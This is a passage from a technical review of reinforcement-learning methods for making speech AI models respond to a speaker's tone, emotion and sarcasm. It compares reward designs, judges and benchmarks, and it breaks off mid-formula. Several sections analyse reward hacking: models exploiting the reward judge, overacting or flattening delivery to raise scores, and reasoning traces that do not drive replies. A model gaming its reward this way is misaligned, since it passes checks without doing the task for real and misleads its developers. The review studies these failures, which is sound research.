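The synthetic pairs give the clearest evidence that the model responds to the voice. The supervised model adapted its reply on just over half of the pairs and the GRPO model on nearly three quarters, by the same rough calculation that gave about one in seven for GPT-4o.

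Supervised training contributed most of the improvement. By the judge's scores, GRPO then closed just over half of the remaining gap to the cascade, and by the listeners' ratings about a third. The gains were uneven across the cues:

| Cue | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Emotion | 4.09 | 4.49 |
| Sarcasm | 4.29 | 4.54 |
| Gender | 3.53 | 4.24 |

GRPO helped most with gender, where the supervised model had done worst, and hardly at all with age, where it already did well. The listeners' ratings show a similar pattern.

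Reinforcement learning also reduced the number of examples needed. A model trained on 20 hours of examples and then with GRPO did better than one trained on all 100 hours without it. Ten hours followed by GRPO roughly matched 50 hours of supervised training without it. With only five hours, GRPO brought no improvement, because the fine-tuned model produced too few good replies to train a reliable reward model.

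The saving is mostly in human work. At the team's rate of 100 hours for 10,000 examples, 20 hours is about 2,000 examples, and somebody had to pick each one from the synthesised versions. The method needs more computing, since the judge has to run several models on every reply it scores. It therefore suits a company with plenty of processors and few voice actors.

In the November 2025 version, the team divided a fixed number of labelled prompts between examples and the reward model. Using more of them for examples improved the result until the reward model became inaccurate. This may be because better examples improve both the model itself and the replies that GRPO has to choose from.

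### How much carries over to human speech

All the examples and most of the GRPO prompts were synthetic, so it matters whether the training carries over to recordings of people. Yang and colleagues tested this in the November 2025 version with clips from IEMOCAP and MELD, the collections of acted scenes and television dialogue. They also tried running GRPO on other clips from the same two collections, with the following results from the judge:

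| Training | IEMOCAP | MELD |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, synthetic speech | 4.12 | 3.31 |
| Supervised, then GRPO on synthetic speech | 4.26 | 3.35 |
| GRPO that included IEMOCAP | 4.36 | 3.87 |
| GRPO that included MELD | 4.39 | 3.94 |
| GRPO that included both | 4.39 | 3.95 |

Supervised training on synthetic speech carried over reasonably well to human clips, where the model scored about the same as GPT-4o. GRPO on synthetic speech added little, and almost nothing on MELD, which has background noise and many speakers. Most of the gain appeared only when GRPO included human recordings. In the main results, the GRPO model's scores on human clips, 4.39 on IEMOCAP and 3.93 on MELD, are almost the same as those of the model trained on both collections. The main result on human speech therefore appears to depend on training on human speech from the same sources, although the test clips were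 separate.

More encouragingly, GRPO on IEMOCAP raised the MELD score from 3.35 to 3.87, although the model had not trained on MELD. The two datasets sound quite different, so the model had probably learned something general about human voices. But both consist largely of performances, and actors tend to make emotions clearer than people do on the phone. The datasets are also labeled only for emotion, and Yang and colleagues' evidence for sarcasm, age and gender comes entirely from synthetic voices.

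### Testing with the judge that gave the reward

The benchmark judge that scored the finished model uses the same rubric, kind of text model and method of describing the reply's tone as the judge that supplied the reward. The benchmark judge is also given the user's true style, but its other weaknesses are the same. If AudioReasoner tends to describe a certain exaggerated intonation as "warm and caring", GRPO will reinforce that intonation and the benchmark will reward it too. A high benchmark score therefore can't show whether the model suits speakers better or only suits the judge better.

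The outside listeners' ratings are the best check on whether the model merely learned to exploit the judge. That is unlikely, because the listeners did not use the rubric and still rated the GRPO model above the supervised one, 4.30 to 4.00. The gain was 7.7% in their ratings and about 10% in the judge's, and exploitation could account for part of the difference. But the listeners were also more tolerant of tone-deaf replies, which left less room for improvement and would explain the difference equally well. The sample is too small to draw conclusions from a difference of that size.

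A test that played no part in training would help. *ParaBridge* (2026), a later method for turning what a speech model detects into suitable replies, includes one. The average score rose from 3.27 to 3.92 on EchoMind, the empathy benchmark with fixed transcripts, which is outside the method's training domain. Scores on general ability barely changed, with a drop of 0.35 on VoiceBench. A comparable result for Yang and colleagues' model would be better evidence of its general abilities than another point on ParaS2SBench.

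The judge and the listeners assessed only single exchanges. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang et al., 2025) describes existing evaluation methods as inadequate for complex, multi-turn spoken dialogue. This gap affects training as well as testing, because the reward model scores a reply before the user has responded to it. If the model asks the angry resident what worries them about the mall and the resident becomes angrier, the reply keeps its score of 5, and GRPO makes it more likely.

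## Rewarding perception and reasoning as well as the reply

The reward model that Yang and colleagues trained scores only the finished reply, so a model that is gentle with everybody scores well whenever the speaker is sad. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) classify such successes. They study models that choose between two spoken replies, and they test separately whether a model can identify the speaker's emotion and whether it can choose the right reply when given the emotion in writing. If a model fails both tests but still chooses the right reply to a recording, they call this an "accidental success". If it fails only the first test, they call the success a shortcut.

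Wang and colleagues built EchoChat on the argument that training should reward a model's perception and reasoning as well as its reply. Someone sobbing and someone a little low are both sad but need different support, so a model that has only learned to be kind to sad people will often misjudge one of them. Mistakes also carry forward. If the model takes a sarcastic remark as sincere, it will probably misjudge what the speaker wants and choose the wrong way to help. A single score for the reply doesn't show which step went wrong.

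Rewarding only the reply can still discourage guessing if the prompts are contrastive pairs, because a model has to use the sound to do well on both versions. The case for rewarding perception directly is therefore that it should teach the model faster or more reliably, which an experiment can check.

### How EchoChat reasons before it replies

Before it speaks, EchoChat writes a reasoning trace that the user doesn't hear. In one example, a user says "Oh, fantastic!" about a neighbour whose backyard has become a round-the-clock building site. In the perception stage, the model notes the falling intonation, the high energy and the stress on words such as "fantastic", and identifies contemptuous frustration. In the mental-state stage, it infers that the user mainly wants someone to acknowledge how unfair this is, and doesn't want a lecture. In the strategy stage, it decides to acknowledge the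 unfairness first, offer a practical step only if the user wants one, and speak in a comforting voice, and its spoken reply then begins with "Ugh".

The model learned this format from 100,000 examples with synthetic speech. GPT-5.1 wrote the traces and replies, and software measured the pitch, energy, pace and stress that the traces describe. A model trained this way can learn to produce convincing sentences about intonation without using the recording, because such sentences usually come next in the training examples.

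To counter this, Wang and colleagues added a term to the loss. Whenever a model generates a token, it spreads a fixed amount of attention, which adds up to 1, over the tokens that came before. The team measures how much of it goes to the user's recording while the model writes the perception stage:

ρ = average, over the perception tokens, of the attention each one gives to the audio tokens

loss = usual loss − λ × ρ

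Here λ sets how much the term counts. The loss falls as more attention goes to the audio, and the audio's share of attention, ρ, rose from 1.42% to 3.35%. That rise is weak evidence of better perception, because the training directly rewarded a higher ρ, and a model can attend to a sound and still misinterpret it. The accuracy figures are better evidence. With the term, the model identified the emotion 77% of the time instead of 65%, and its intensity 91% of the time instead of 72%. Its score for describing the content hardly changed (4.75 to 4.79), as one would expect if the term mainly helped with the sound.

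The model may still sometimes guess how a voice sounds. In another of the paper's examples, a nervous presenter mentions that their hands are shaking and then notices the CEO nodding. In the trace, the model describes the voice as "Likely tight, higher-arousal delivery early on". Since the model has access to the recording, "likely" suggests that it based this description on the words about shaking hands.

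### The gated reward

After supervised training comes GRPO, with four outputs per prompt. An LLM judge scores each of the three reasoning stages from 0 to 5, and dividing by five gives s₁ for perception, s₂ for mental state and s₃ for strategy. With a plain weighted average, a good strategy could make up for a misread voice. EchoChat's reward prevents this with gates:

reasoning reward = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂g₁ + α₃s₃g₁g₂

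The weights α add up to 1. The gate g₁ is 1 if the perception score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and g₂ works the same way for the mental-state score. The later stages therefore add to the reward only if the earlier scores are high enough.

Suppose the model misreads the angry mall speaker as mildly sad. It then guesses from the words that they are worried about the neighbourhood, and sensibly decides to ask about it. The judge gives the three stages 0.4, 1 and 1. The table uses equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, both invented, to compare this output with two others:

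| Output | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the voice, then guesses well | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Reads the voice well, adequate after that | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reads the voice perfectly, misjudges the need | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

Without gates, the lucky guess scores higher than the output that interpreted the voice well but was only adequate afterwards. Adding gates puts the lucky guess last by a wide margin. This change in ranking matters more for GRPO than the size of the scores.

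The gates also make the reward change sharply near the threshold. If the judge had given the lucky guess 0.6 for perception instead of 0.4, a difference of one point on its five-point scale, the reward would have risen from 0.13 to 0.87. A judge that is often off by one point would therefore add a lot of noise there.

The gates apply only to the reasoning, which makes up half of the total reward. The reply makes up 40%, whether or not the model read the voice correctly, and correct format makes up the other 10%. An output that misreads the voice but happens to give a perfect reply therefore gets 0.5 × 0.13 + 0.4 + 0.1, or about 0.57 out of 1.

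### Separate credit for each part of the output

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, which is crude for EchoChat, whose training examples average 278 words of reasoning and 79 words of reply. Wang and colleagues divide each output into four parts (the three reasoning stages and the reply) and compute a separate advantage for each part by comparing it with the same part of the other outputs.

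Four invented outputs illustrate the difference. Only the perception stage and the reply count, with equal weight and no gates. Output A reads the voice perfectly but replies badly, while B, C and D misread the voice but reply well.

| Output | Perception score | Reply score | Average | Single advantage | Perception advantage | Reply advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | +1.73 | −1.73 |
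| B, C and D | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.58 |

The four outputs tie under a single advantage, so the model learns nothing from them. Separate advantages let it learn from A how to interpret the voice and from the other three how to reply.

As a side effect, the weights in the gated reward cancel out almost exactly, because the formula divides each part's scores by their own spread. A stage with a small weight therefore influences its tokens as much as one with a large weight. The split between reasoning and reply matters only when the software can't find the boundaries between the parts and falls back to a single advantage. The example also shows the limit of the gates again, because the replies of B, C and D become more probable even though the model misread the speaker.

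### What each reward contributed

Wang and colleagues trained seven versions of the model and scored them out of 10 on EchoEval, their benchmark of acted recordings. Every version trained with reinforcement learning started from the supervised model with the attention term and also had the format reward.

| Training | Perception | Reasoning | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 4.88 | 5.46 | 7.96 |
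| Supervised, with attention term | 6.81 | 6.75 | 8.64 |
| Reasoning reward | 8.01 | 8.26 | 8.40 |
| Reasoning reward, separate credit | 8.20 | 8.44 | 8.49 |
| Reply reward | 7.87 | 7.30 | 9.23 |
| Both rewards | 8.15 | 8.15 | 9.18 |
| Both rewards, separate credit (full system) | 8.23 | 8.43 | 9.26 |

Training with the reply reward but no reward for reasoning gives a reply score of 9.23, compared with 9.26 for the full system. A gap of 0.03 on a ten-point scale is too small to count as an improvement. The reasoning rewards raise the reasoning score by 1.13 points and the perception score by 0.36.

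When the team rewarded the reasoning but not the reply, perception and reasoning improved a lot, but the replies got slightly worse, falling from 8.64 to 8.40. A model can evidently learn to describe a speaker's needs better without meeting them any better. The effect in the other direction was larger, with the reply reward alone raising perception from 6.81 to 7.87. This fits the objection that rewarding good replies already pushes the model to use cues in the speaker's voice.

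The attention term provides the best support for the original argument. It improved perception by 1.93 points and the replies by 0.68, without rewarding either. The full system's replies scored 1.30 points higher than those of plain supervised training, and the attention term and the reply reward together account for 1.27 of those points.

The reasoning rewards may have some benefit that EchoEval doesn't detect. Scores above 9 leave little room for improvement, and the benchmark apparently has no contrastive pairs, which might show a difference between the full system and the version with only the reply reward.

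The reasoning scores are also harder to interpret than the reply scores. GPT-5.1 drafted EchoEval's reference answers for reasoning, and three annotators with a background in psychology then revised them. EchoChat also learned to reason from GPT-5.1's traces, so some of its high score may come from reasoning similarly to GPT-5.1. Agreement between the automatic judge and people was also lowest for reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.88 for perception and 0.83 for replies.

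A separate analysis measured how often the model stays right from one stage to the next. When the reasoning was right, the baseline's reply was also right in 48% of cases. This rose to 51% for the system without the gates, 55% for the system without separate credit and 68% for the full system. These differences are much larger than those in the average reply scores. However, a better model will give more right replies whether or not its reasoning was right, so the figures would be more informative alongside how often the reply was right when the reasoning was wrong. If that were also near 68% for the full system, getting the reasoning right would be making no difference to the reply.

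Three annotators also rated the finished system, scoring 120 anonymised samples from multi-turn conversations, 20 from each of six models, on a scale of 1 to 5. EchoChat got 4.90 for content and 4.70 for audio. Qwen3-Omni, the closest competitor, got 4.50 and 4.60, and Kimi-Audio, from which EchoChat started, got 3.40 and 3.20. The gain over Kimi-Audio is convincing, but the 0.1 advantage over Qwen3-Omni in audio is too small to be convincing with 20 samples per model. The comparison also left out the partly trained versions of EchoChat, so it doesn't show whether people would notice what the reasoning rewards added.

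The paper lists three limitations. It doesn't cover real-time interaction, large-scale personalisation or memory of a user across long-term conversations. Real-time interaction may be the hardest of these, because the model has to write a trace several times as long as the reply before it starts to speak.

### PALLM's simpler reward for perception

A team at Meta tested a simpler version of the idea in *Aligning Paralinguistic Understanding and Generation in Speech LLMs via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. Their model, PALLM, takes in speech and replies in text. It learns to label the speaker's sentiment as positive, neutral or negative, and to write a fitting reply. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it reasons before each answer and gets a reward of +1 or −1. A simple rule checks the sentiment label, and an LLM judge that sees the transcript and the true emotion decides whether the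 reply is appropriate.

The team compared four versions on three collections of recordings. Expresso and IEMOCAP also supplied training data, while RAVDESS was new to the model. The percentages are for Expresso, IEMOCAP and RAVDESS, in that order.

| Training | Correct sentiment | Appropriate replies |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, replies only | 41 / 46 / 28 | 61 / 57 / 30 |
| Supervised, both tasks | 74 / 59 / 54 | 65 / 59 / 36 |
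| Then GRPO on replies only | 74 / 56 / 57 | 73 / 70 / 44 |
| Then GRPO on both tasks | 74 / 57 / 59 | 77 / 73 / 48 |

Rewarding sentiment as well as replies added three or four points to the share of appropriate replies on every collection, a clearer benefit than EchoChat's reasoning rewards. But the results don't fully support the paper's explanation that the sentiment task grounds the model in the speaker's voice and prevents lexical shortcuts. Sentiment accuracy barely changed between the two GRPO versions, so the better replies didn't come from noticeably better recognition. The sentiment reward checks only the label, so a model that guesses "negative" from the words and then writes a sentence about low pitch gets the same +1 as one that used the pitch. Anger and sadness also share a label, although they often call for different replies.

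The results suggest that these models find it harder to respond appropriately to an emotion than to recognise it. Adding sentiment to the supervised training raised accuracy on Expresso by 33 points but appropriate replies by only four. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest sentiment accuracy on RAVDESS, 61.4%, but only 31.3% of its replies there were appropriate. RAVDESS uses a small set of repeated sentences, as Miller and colleagues point out, so the words reveal little about the speaker's emotion. PALLM's best version replied appropriately to fewer than half of those recordings. The paper attributes the lower scores to the unfamiliar data, which may be part of the reason.

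In a blind review of 100 Expresso examples, people judged 76% of PALLM's replies appropriate, compared with 68% for GPT-4o Audio and 62% for the supervised model. The gap between PALLM and GPT-4o Audio is small enough to be due to chance. The review didn't include the version trained with GRPO on replies only, so it can't confirm that the sentiment reward helped.

PALLM and EchoChat both give the judge of the reply the user's emotion in writing. This is sensible, because a judge that has to work out the emotion from one recording may reward replies almost at random. When Miller and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro one recording and two possible replies, it chose the right reply 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 84% of the time when it had both versions of the recording and had to match them to the replies. However, giving the judge the emotion requires emotion labels,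 which Yang and colleagues' GRPO stage did not need.

### Written critique instead of a score

*Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy* objects to rewards of this kind because no single reply to an upset person is correct, and a number can't express what is good or bad about a reply. The first objection applies more to supervised training, where the model copies one reference reply, than to scores, since two quite different replies can both get a 5. The second does apply to scores, because only a critique can identify a specific fault.

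The team first trained a model called EmpathyEval on 18,000 synthetic Mandarin dialogues, each with a critique written by GPT-4. EmpathyEval then wrote critiques of existing replies. To train their dialogue model, ReEmpathy, the team cut each reply and its critique into short pieces and alternated them, so ReEmpathy learns to speak briefly, write a short silent reflection, and speak again. This avoids the long wait before EchoChat's reply. But each critique concerns the whole reply, so a piece of reflection may not refer to the words next to it, which the team lists as a limitation.

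The gains were very small. On EmpathyEval's scale of 1 to 5, the starting model averaged 2.789, ordinary supervised training raised this to 2.956, and ReEmpathy reached 2.963. A version that reflected once, before speaking, averaged 2.907, lower than supervised training without reflection. The gap was wider in GPT-4's ratings, at 3.82 for ReEmpathy and 3.73 for supervised training. Because the paper relies on numerical scores for these comparisons, it is hard to tell whether critique captured something the scores miss.

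The most useful experiment instructed ReEmpathy not to reflect. Its average fell from 2.963 to 2.939, just below that of ordinary supervised training. The drop is small, but it comes from removing reflection within the same model, so it is more direct evidence that reflection affects the reply than comparing two separately trained models would be.

### Testing whether the reasoning drives the reply

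A model may write a reasoning trace without using the speaker's voice, or it may write an accurate trace and then ignore it when replying. High scores for both reasoning and replies don't rule out either failure. EchoEval asks for the perception, the reasoning and the reply in separate prompts, so the reasoning it scores is not the trace that led to the reply.

Reading the trace can expose some of the problems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) score traces from nine audio models on qualities such as whether each step follows from the one before. In one example, a model named a speaker's accent correctly, but its trace only repeated the label and gave no evidence from the pronunciation. They call a trace with no effect on the answer "decoration", and they identify it when accurate answers come with poor traces. That pattern is a reasonable warning sign, but showing that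 a trace had no effect requires changing it and checking whether the answer changes.

Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, altered the reasoning traces of two models that answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. Cutting the trace short, adding mistakes or replacing it with filler text changed the answers, and larger alterations changed them more. Only rewording the trace left the answers almost the same, so the content of the reasoning did influence the answer. The connection between the reasoning and the sound was weaker. Given silence instead of a recording, Audio Flamingo 3 still wrote reasoning that scored 3.65 out of 5 for similarity to its original reasoning on one benchmark. Adding a voice that named a wrong answer cut its accuracy at identifying animals from about 75% to about 25%.

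The same tests would work for a voice model that holds a conversation. A tester could take the angry recording of the mall sentence and change the trace to describe a delighted speaker. If the reply becomes cheerful, it depends on the trace. If the reply still suits an angry person, the model is either using the recording directly or giving its usual reply to those words, and swapping in the happy recording would show which. As a control, *VeriSpoof* (2026), a system for detecting faked speech, edits a statement that isn't evidence for the decision and checks that the decision stays the same. For the mall sentence, the reply shouldn't change if the trace gets a minor detail of the speaker's pace wrong.

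*VeriSpoof* also trains the model to follow its reasoning. In a fifth of the training examples that include reasoning, the team reversed the statement about where the fake segment was and trained only the decision that came after it. The model learned to act on the statement without learning to write false ones. A voice model could be trained similarly by swapping the emotion named in its reasoning. But a model that always follows its reasoning will repeat every mistake in it, while one that also responds directly to the recording can sometimes give an angry person a good reply after describing them as sad.

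## Rewarding the sound of the reply

One recording of "I'm sorry about that, let me find out what happened" can suit an angry caller better than another. To reward the better one, a developer has to decide how the voice should sound. Research teams have used at least three targets.

### Three targets for delivery

EchoChat's training includes, alongside its other rewards, a yes-or-no score for the voice. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to give 1 if the emotion in the reply "matches the user's state" and 0 if it doesn't. Taken literally, this rewards an angry reply to a caller who is furious about a late refund, but "matches" could also mean a voice that suits an angry person, such as the comforting one in EchoChat's own example. In practice, its meaning depends on the reward model's training data. The team used 50,000 replies from their dataset as good cases and synthesised speech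 in other emotional styles as mismatches, so the reward model learned to prefer whatever tone the dataset's replies had.

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded human replies as the target. A model's reply scores well if the emotion in its voice resembles that of the person who actually answered. The score therefore depends on who that person was, so if a bored clerk answered the furious caller, a bored voice would score well.

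Yang and colleagues' judge reads a description of the reply's tone and decides whether the tone suits the exchange. In their example of the angry resident and the new mall, the fitting reply has an empathetic voice.

The table shows how the three targets would treat three ways of speaking the same apology, if the recorded person was the bored clerk:

| Tone of the reply | Matches the caller's anger (literal reading) | Resembles the recorded reply | Suits the exchange |
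|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Yes | No | No |
| Bored | No | Yes | No |
| Calm and concerned | No | No | Yes |

A cheerful reply to a happy caller would usually satisfy all three targets. They call for different tones mainly when the caller is upset, which is also when the wrong tone does the most harm. Whether hearing their own emotion in the reply helps an upset person is a separate question.

A yes-or-no score also gives GRPO few differences to learn from. EchoChat's training compares four outputs per prompt. If the model's tone is already scored as a match nine times out of ten, all four outputs match in about two thirds of the groups (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66) and get the same audio score. A slightly wrong tone also gets the same score as a badly wrong one. On EchoEval, EchoChat scored 4.65 out of 5 for audio, up from 3.42 for Kimi-Audio, its starting point, but below Covo-Audio (4.75) and Qwen3-Omni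 (4.80). It scored higher than both on content.

### Descriptions of tone and emotion labels

A judge that works from text needs to be told how the reply sounded. Yang and colleagues tested whether an emotion label or a sentence describing the tone works better. In each version, the judge received both transcripts and the user's true speaking style, and only the information about the reply's voice varied.

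| What the judge learns about the reply's voice | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Description of the tone | 0.776 |
| Nothing | 0.757 |
| Description and emotion label | 0.743 |
| Emotion label | 0.731 |

The emotion label did worse than no information, and adding it to the description made the description less useful. Yang and colleagues explain that an emotion is a state the speaker is in, whereas "reassuring" is an attitude towards a listener. "Apologetic", "understanding" and "professional" are attitudes too, and none of them corresponds neatly to happiness, sadness or any other basic emotion. A classifier that has to choose an emotion for a reassuring voice might call it sad. The text model would then treat the reply to the angry caller as gloomy and give it a lower score. The psychologist Paul Ekman's standard list of six basic emotions also includes anger, fear and disgust,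 which a voice assistant should seldom express.

The gaps are small, but providing the label scored lower than providing no information for all four cues in the benchmark, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. The benefit of the description varied more by cue. It raised the correlation from 0.731 to 0.779 for sarcasm, where a good reply often has to sound apologetic, but made no real difference for gender (0.705 and 0.702).

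The second row of the table matters more for training. A judge given no information about the reply's voice still reached 0.757, which accounts for about 57% of the variation in human scores, compared with 60% when the description is included. Most of the judge's agreement with people therefore comes from the words. This may be partly because the replies in the test differed more in content than in delivery. Still, a model trained on such a judge gets far more feedback on its words than on its delivery.

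### Pairs that differ only in delivery

Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing spoken versions of the same sentence. Their model transcribes the user, writes a text reply and then speaks it, so it can speak one text many times. They made the emotion pairs in four steps:

1. The model answers a turn from Switchboard, a collection of about 300 hours of spontaneous telephone conversations. It writes ten possible replies and speaks each of them ten times.
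2. Emotion2vec, the model of emotional speech that Yang and colleagues also used, converts each spoken version into a list of numbers that represents its emotion. It does the same for the reply the person on the recording gave, and software calculates how similar the two lists are.
3. The most similar version becomes the preferred reply and the least similar the rejected one. The pair stays in the dataset only if the two scores differ by more than 2%, so that training doesn't learn from differences that may be noise.
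4. DPO trains the model on the pairs. Its loss uses the probability of the speech given the text, and both versions have the same text, so the training signal concerns only the sound.

The third step compares versions of the same sentence, but the person in the human recording usually says a different sentence. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker says they have been somewhere for two weeks already. The person in the recording answers, "Oh, my gosh! So, who?", while the trained model answers, "Oh, well, I'm glad you're doing well." Rewarding the model for sounding like the human reply would favour saying its mild remark with astonishment.

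Arora and colleagues built three other sets of pairs in a similar way. An LLM judged which text replies were more coherent and relevant. UTMOS, a program that predicts how natural listeners would find a recording, picked the best and worst sound. A speech recogniser identified versions whose words were hard to make out. The four sets contain 165,700 pairs, of which 21,600, or 13%, concern emotion. The team then trained the model on each set separately and on all of them together:

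| Reward | Pairs | Test measure | Before | This reward alone | All four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 51,100 | LLM's score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Audio quality | 32,000 | UTMOS | 2.16 | 3.06 | 2.85 |
| Intelligibility | 61,000 | Word errors, % (lower is better) | 6.1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Emotion | 21,600 | Average rank (lower is better) | 2.29 | 1.98 | 3.00 |

Each reward improved its own measure when used alone. With all four together, the first three measures stayed well above their starting points, but the emotion measure ended up worse than before this training.

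To measure emotion, the team ranked five systems on each utterance by how closely their emotion resembled that of the human reply, then averaged each system's ranks. The five averages must add up to 15, so one system's average can improve only if another's gets worse. The model with all four rewards is exactly in the middle. The ranks don't show how large the differences between systems are.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the reward for meaning pushed the model towards safe, generic replies such as "Yeah, I think that's true", which leave little room for expression. Alternatively, the reward for audio quality may have worked against the reward for emotion. The human replies are telephone recordings, and if Emotion2vec is sensitive to the sound of the phone line as well as the emotion, a cleaner voice will score as less similar to them. Moshi, another voice model in the comparison, fits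 this explanation, with the highest audio quality (3.34) and by far the worst emotion rank (4.92). The paper doesn't report an emotion rank for the model trained only on audio quality, which would help to settle the question.

The improvement from 2.29 to 1.98 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Emotion2vec supplied both the reward and the test score, the results come from a single training run, and the paper reports no listening test. DPO evidently improved the voice's Emotion2vec score, but people may not have found the voice more fitting.

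### Training synthesisers to express a named emotion

In emotional speech synthesis, the user supplies the text and names the emotion, so the model is trained to follow that instruction rather than judge which emotion suits a caller. The training methods are still relevant to voice models because they give more detailed feedback than one score for a whole reply.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion-Aligned Generation in Diffusion Text to Speech Models via Preference-Guided Optimization*, give feedback while the sound is still taking shape. Their method, EASPO, trains a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until speech remains. At each step, except in the noisiest quarter of the process, the model generates four candidates for the next state. A scorer rates how well each one fits a written description of the emotion, and the best and worst become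 a pair. Training minimises this loss:

loss = ( β × [ log(p₁(best) / p₀(best)) − log(p₁(worst) / p₀(worst)) ] − [ score(best) − score(worst) ] )²

The first bracket is the same as in DPO, with p₁ for the current model and p₀ for the starting one. DPO can always lower its loss by pushing the two candidates' probabilities further apart. Here the loss reaches zero when the shift in probability equals the gap in score, so two candidates with nearly equal scores produce almost no change.

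Shi and colleagues compared the trained model with seven other synthesisers. Its speech scored 99.15 for emotional similarity to reference recordings, against 98.59 for the next best system, and was also closest to the references in rhythm, stress and intonation. Twenty listeners rated its emotional expressiveness at 4.28 out of 5, against 3.79 for the next best system. They also found it more natural (3.94 against 3.63). The trained model's lead was clear in the listeners' ratings but small in the automatic similarity score, which was already close to its maximum.

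*Emo-LiPO* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on emotional intensity, since a synthesiser that can sound angry may not distinguish "slightly angry" from "extremely angry". It trains on ranked lists of five recordings of the same sentence instead of pairs. When the target is "moderately angry", the moderately angry recording ranks first. The slightly and extremely angry ones come next, in random order because they are equally far from the target. They are followed by a neutral recording and one with a different emotion.

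The loss compares every two recordings in the list and weights each comparison by how far apart they are:

weight = |2ᵃ − 2ᵇ| × |log(1 + i) − log(1 + j)|

Here i and j are positions in the list, and a and b are preference values that fall from 1 for first place to 0.2 for fifth. The weight is about 0.94 for the first and fifth recordings and about 0.10 for the first and second, so preferring the wrong emotion to the right one counts about nine times as much as preferring a neighbouring intensity.

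In a listening test with five annotators, Emo-LiPO won 86% of comparisons on intensity control against CosyVoice, the synthesiser it started from. Against a version trained with DPO on pairs of different intensities, it won 89% on speech quality but only 58% on intensity control, so most of the gain in intensity may come from choosing informative pairs. The recordings came from another synthesiser, gpt-4o-mini-tts, so "extremely angry" means whatever that system produces when prompted for it. People checked the order of intensities in the test data, but not in the training data.

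### How a delivery reward can be gamed

A model games a reward when it raises the score without improving what the score stands for. This may have happened in Lin and colleagues' comparison. Training CosyVoice with DPO on randomly chosen emotion pairs raised its emotion similarity from 81.87 to 91.52, but its word errors rose from 4.47% to 12.78% and its predicted naturalness fell. The emotion score alone would not have revealed these problems, since another DPO version with only 4.78% word errors scored almost the same (91.73).

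Rewarding a model for expressing recognisable emotion may also encourage overacting. Lin and colleagues evaluate intensity partly by checking that a classifier recognises strong emotions more often than mild ones. If a developer used the same classifier as a reward, the model could most easily raise its score by exaggerating every emotion, including those a caller would want expressed mildly.

Rewards can also push a model toward a flat voice. Suppose, for illustration, that a flat reply always scores 3, an expressive reply with the right tone scores 5, and one with the wrong tone scores 1. Expressive replies then score higher on average only if the model chooses the right tone more than half the time. A model that misreads most callers will score higher by sounding neutral to everyone. Adding a reward for sounding natural won't correct this if its scorer rates a clear, even voice highly.

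Simple acoustic measures are poor substitutes for a judgement of emotion. When Lin and colleagues ordered their lists by closeness to the target recording in pitch or loudness instead of by the named intensity, the results got worse, especially with pitch.

Following a scorer too closely can also make the speech worse. Shi and colleagues deliberately continue from a random candidate after each step. When they continued from the highest-scoring one instead, emotion similarity fell from 99.15 to 97.78 and predicted naturalness from 4.47 to 4.20. Choosing from eight candidates instead of four also reduced both, which they attribute to artefacts in the audio. With more candidates, the highest score is more likely to be a fluke.

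### One score for many speech tokens

*WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how preference training can damage a voice. It describes models whose speech scores well but sounds unnatural, and cites a 2025 paper on emotional speech synthesis as evidence that models can exploit irrelevant acoustic features to score higher with a reward model.

They trained two voice models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, with scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tested them on VStyle, the benchmark of speaking style. The table gives the average out of 5:

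| Training | VITA-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.55 | 2.56 |
| Good examples only | 2.59 | 2.71 |
| DPO on all tokens | 1.22 | 1.70 |
| GRPO on all tokens | 2.43 | 2.65 |
| WavAlign | 2.91 | 2.90 |

DPO on all tokens did severe damage. VITA-Audio's score on the empathy task fell from 4.01 to 1.05, and its average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 55.0 to 35.1, so the model seems to have broken down generally rather than just lost its expressiveness. The benchmark scores can't show whether the damaged voices became flatter or more exaggerated. GRPO on all tokens changed the scores only slightly, for the worse in one model and for the better in the other.

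Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the makeup of a spoken reply, which has far more speech tokens than text tokens. All the tokens share one score, so a low score for one cold phrase also counts against all the speech tokens that had nothing wrong with them. Over many replies, these unjustified updates to the model should average out to almost nothing, but each one is large enough to disturb the voice a little, and the disturbances accumulate. The text tokens get a clearer signal because the scores depend mostly on the words. Since the same parameters produce both words and sound, the stronger updates for the words can also alter the voice's rhythm and timbre.

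The automatic judge's scores are less reliable for sound than for words. Each model answered 40 prompts about eight times, and people rated the transcripts and the audio separately. The judge agreed with people more closely and more consistently on the transcripts.

Their remedy is to use the reward only for the words. In the WavAlign method, GRPO changes only the probabilities of the text tokens, while supervised training on good examples keeps the speech tokens close to natural speech. The balance between the two varies during training, with this weight for GRPO:

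weight = 0.8 × gate × (variance of the four scores / 4)

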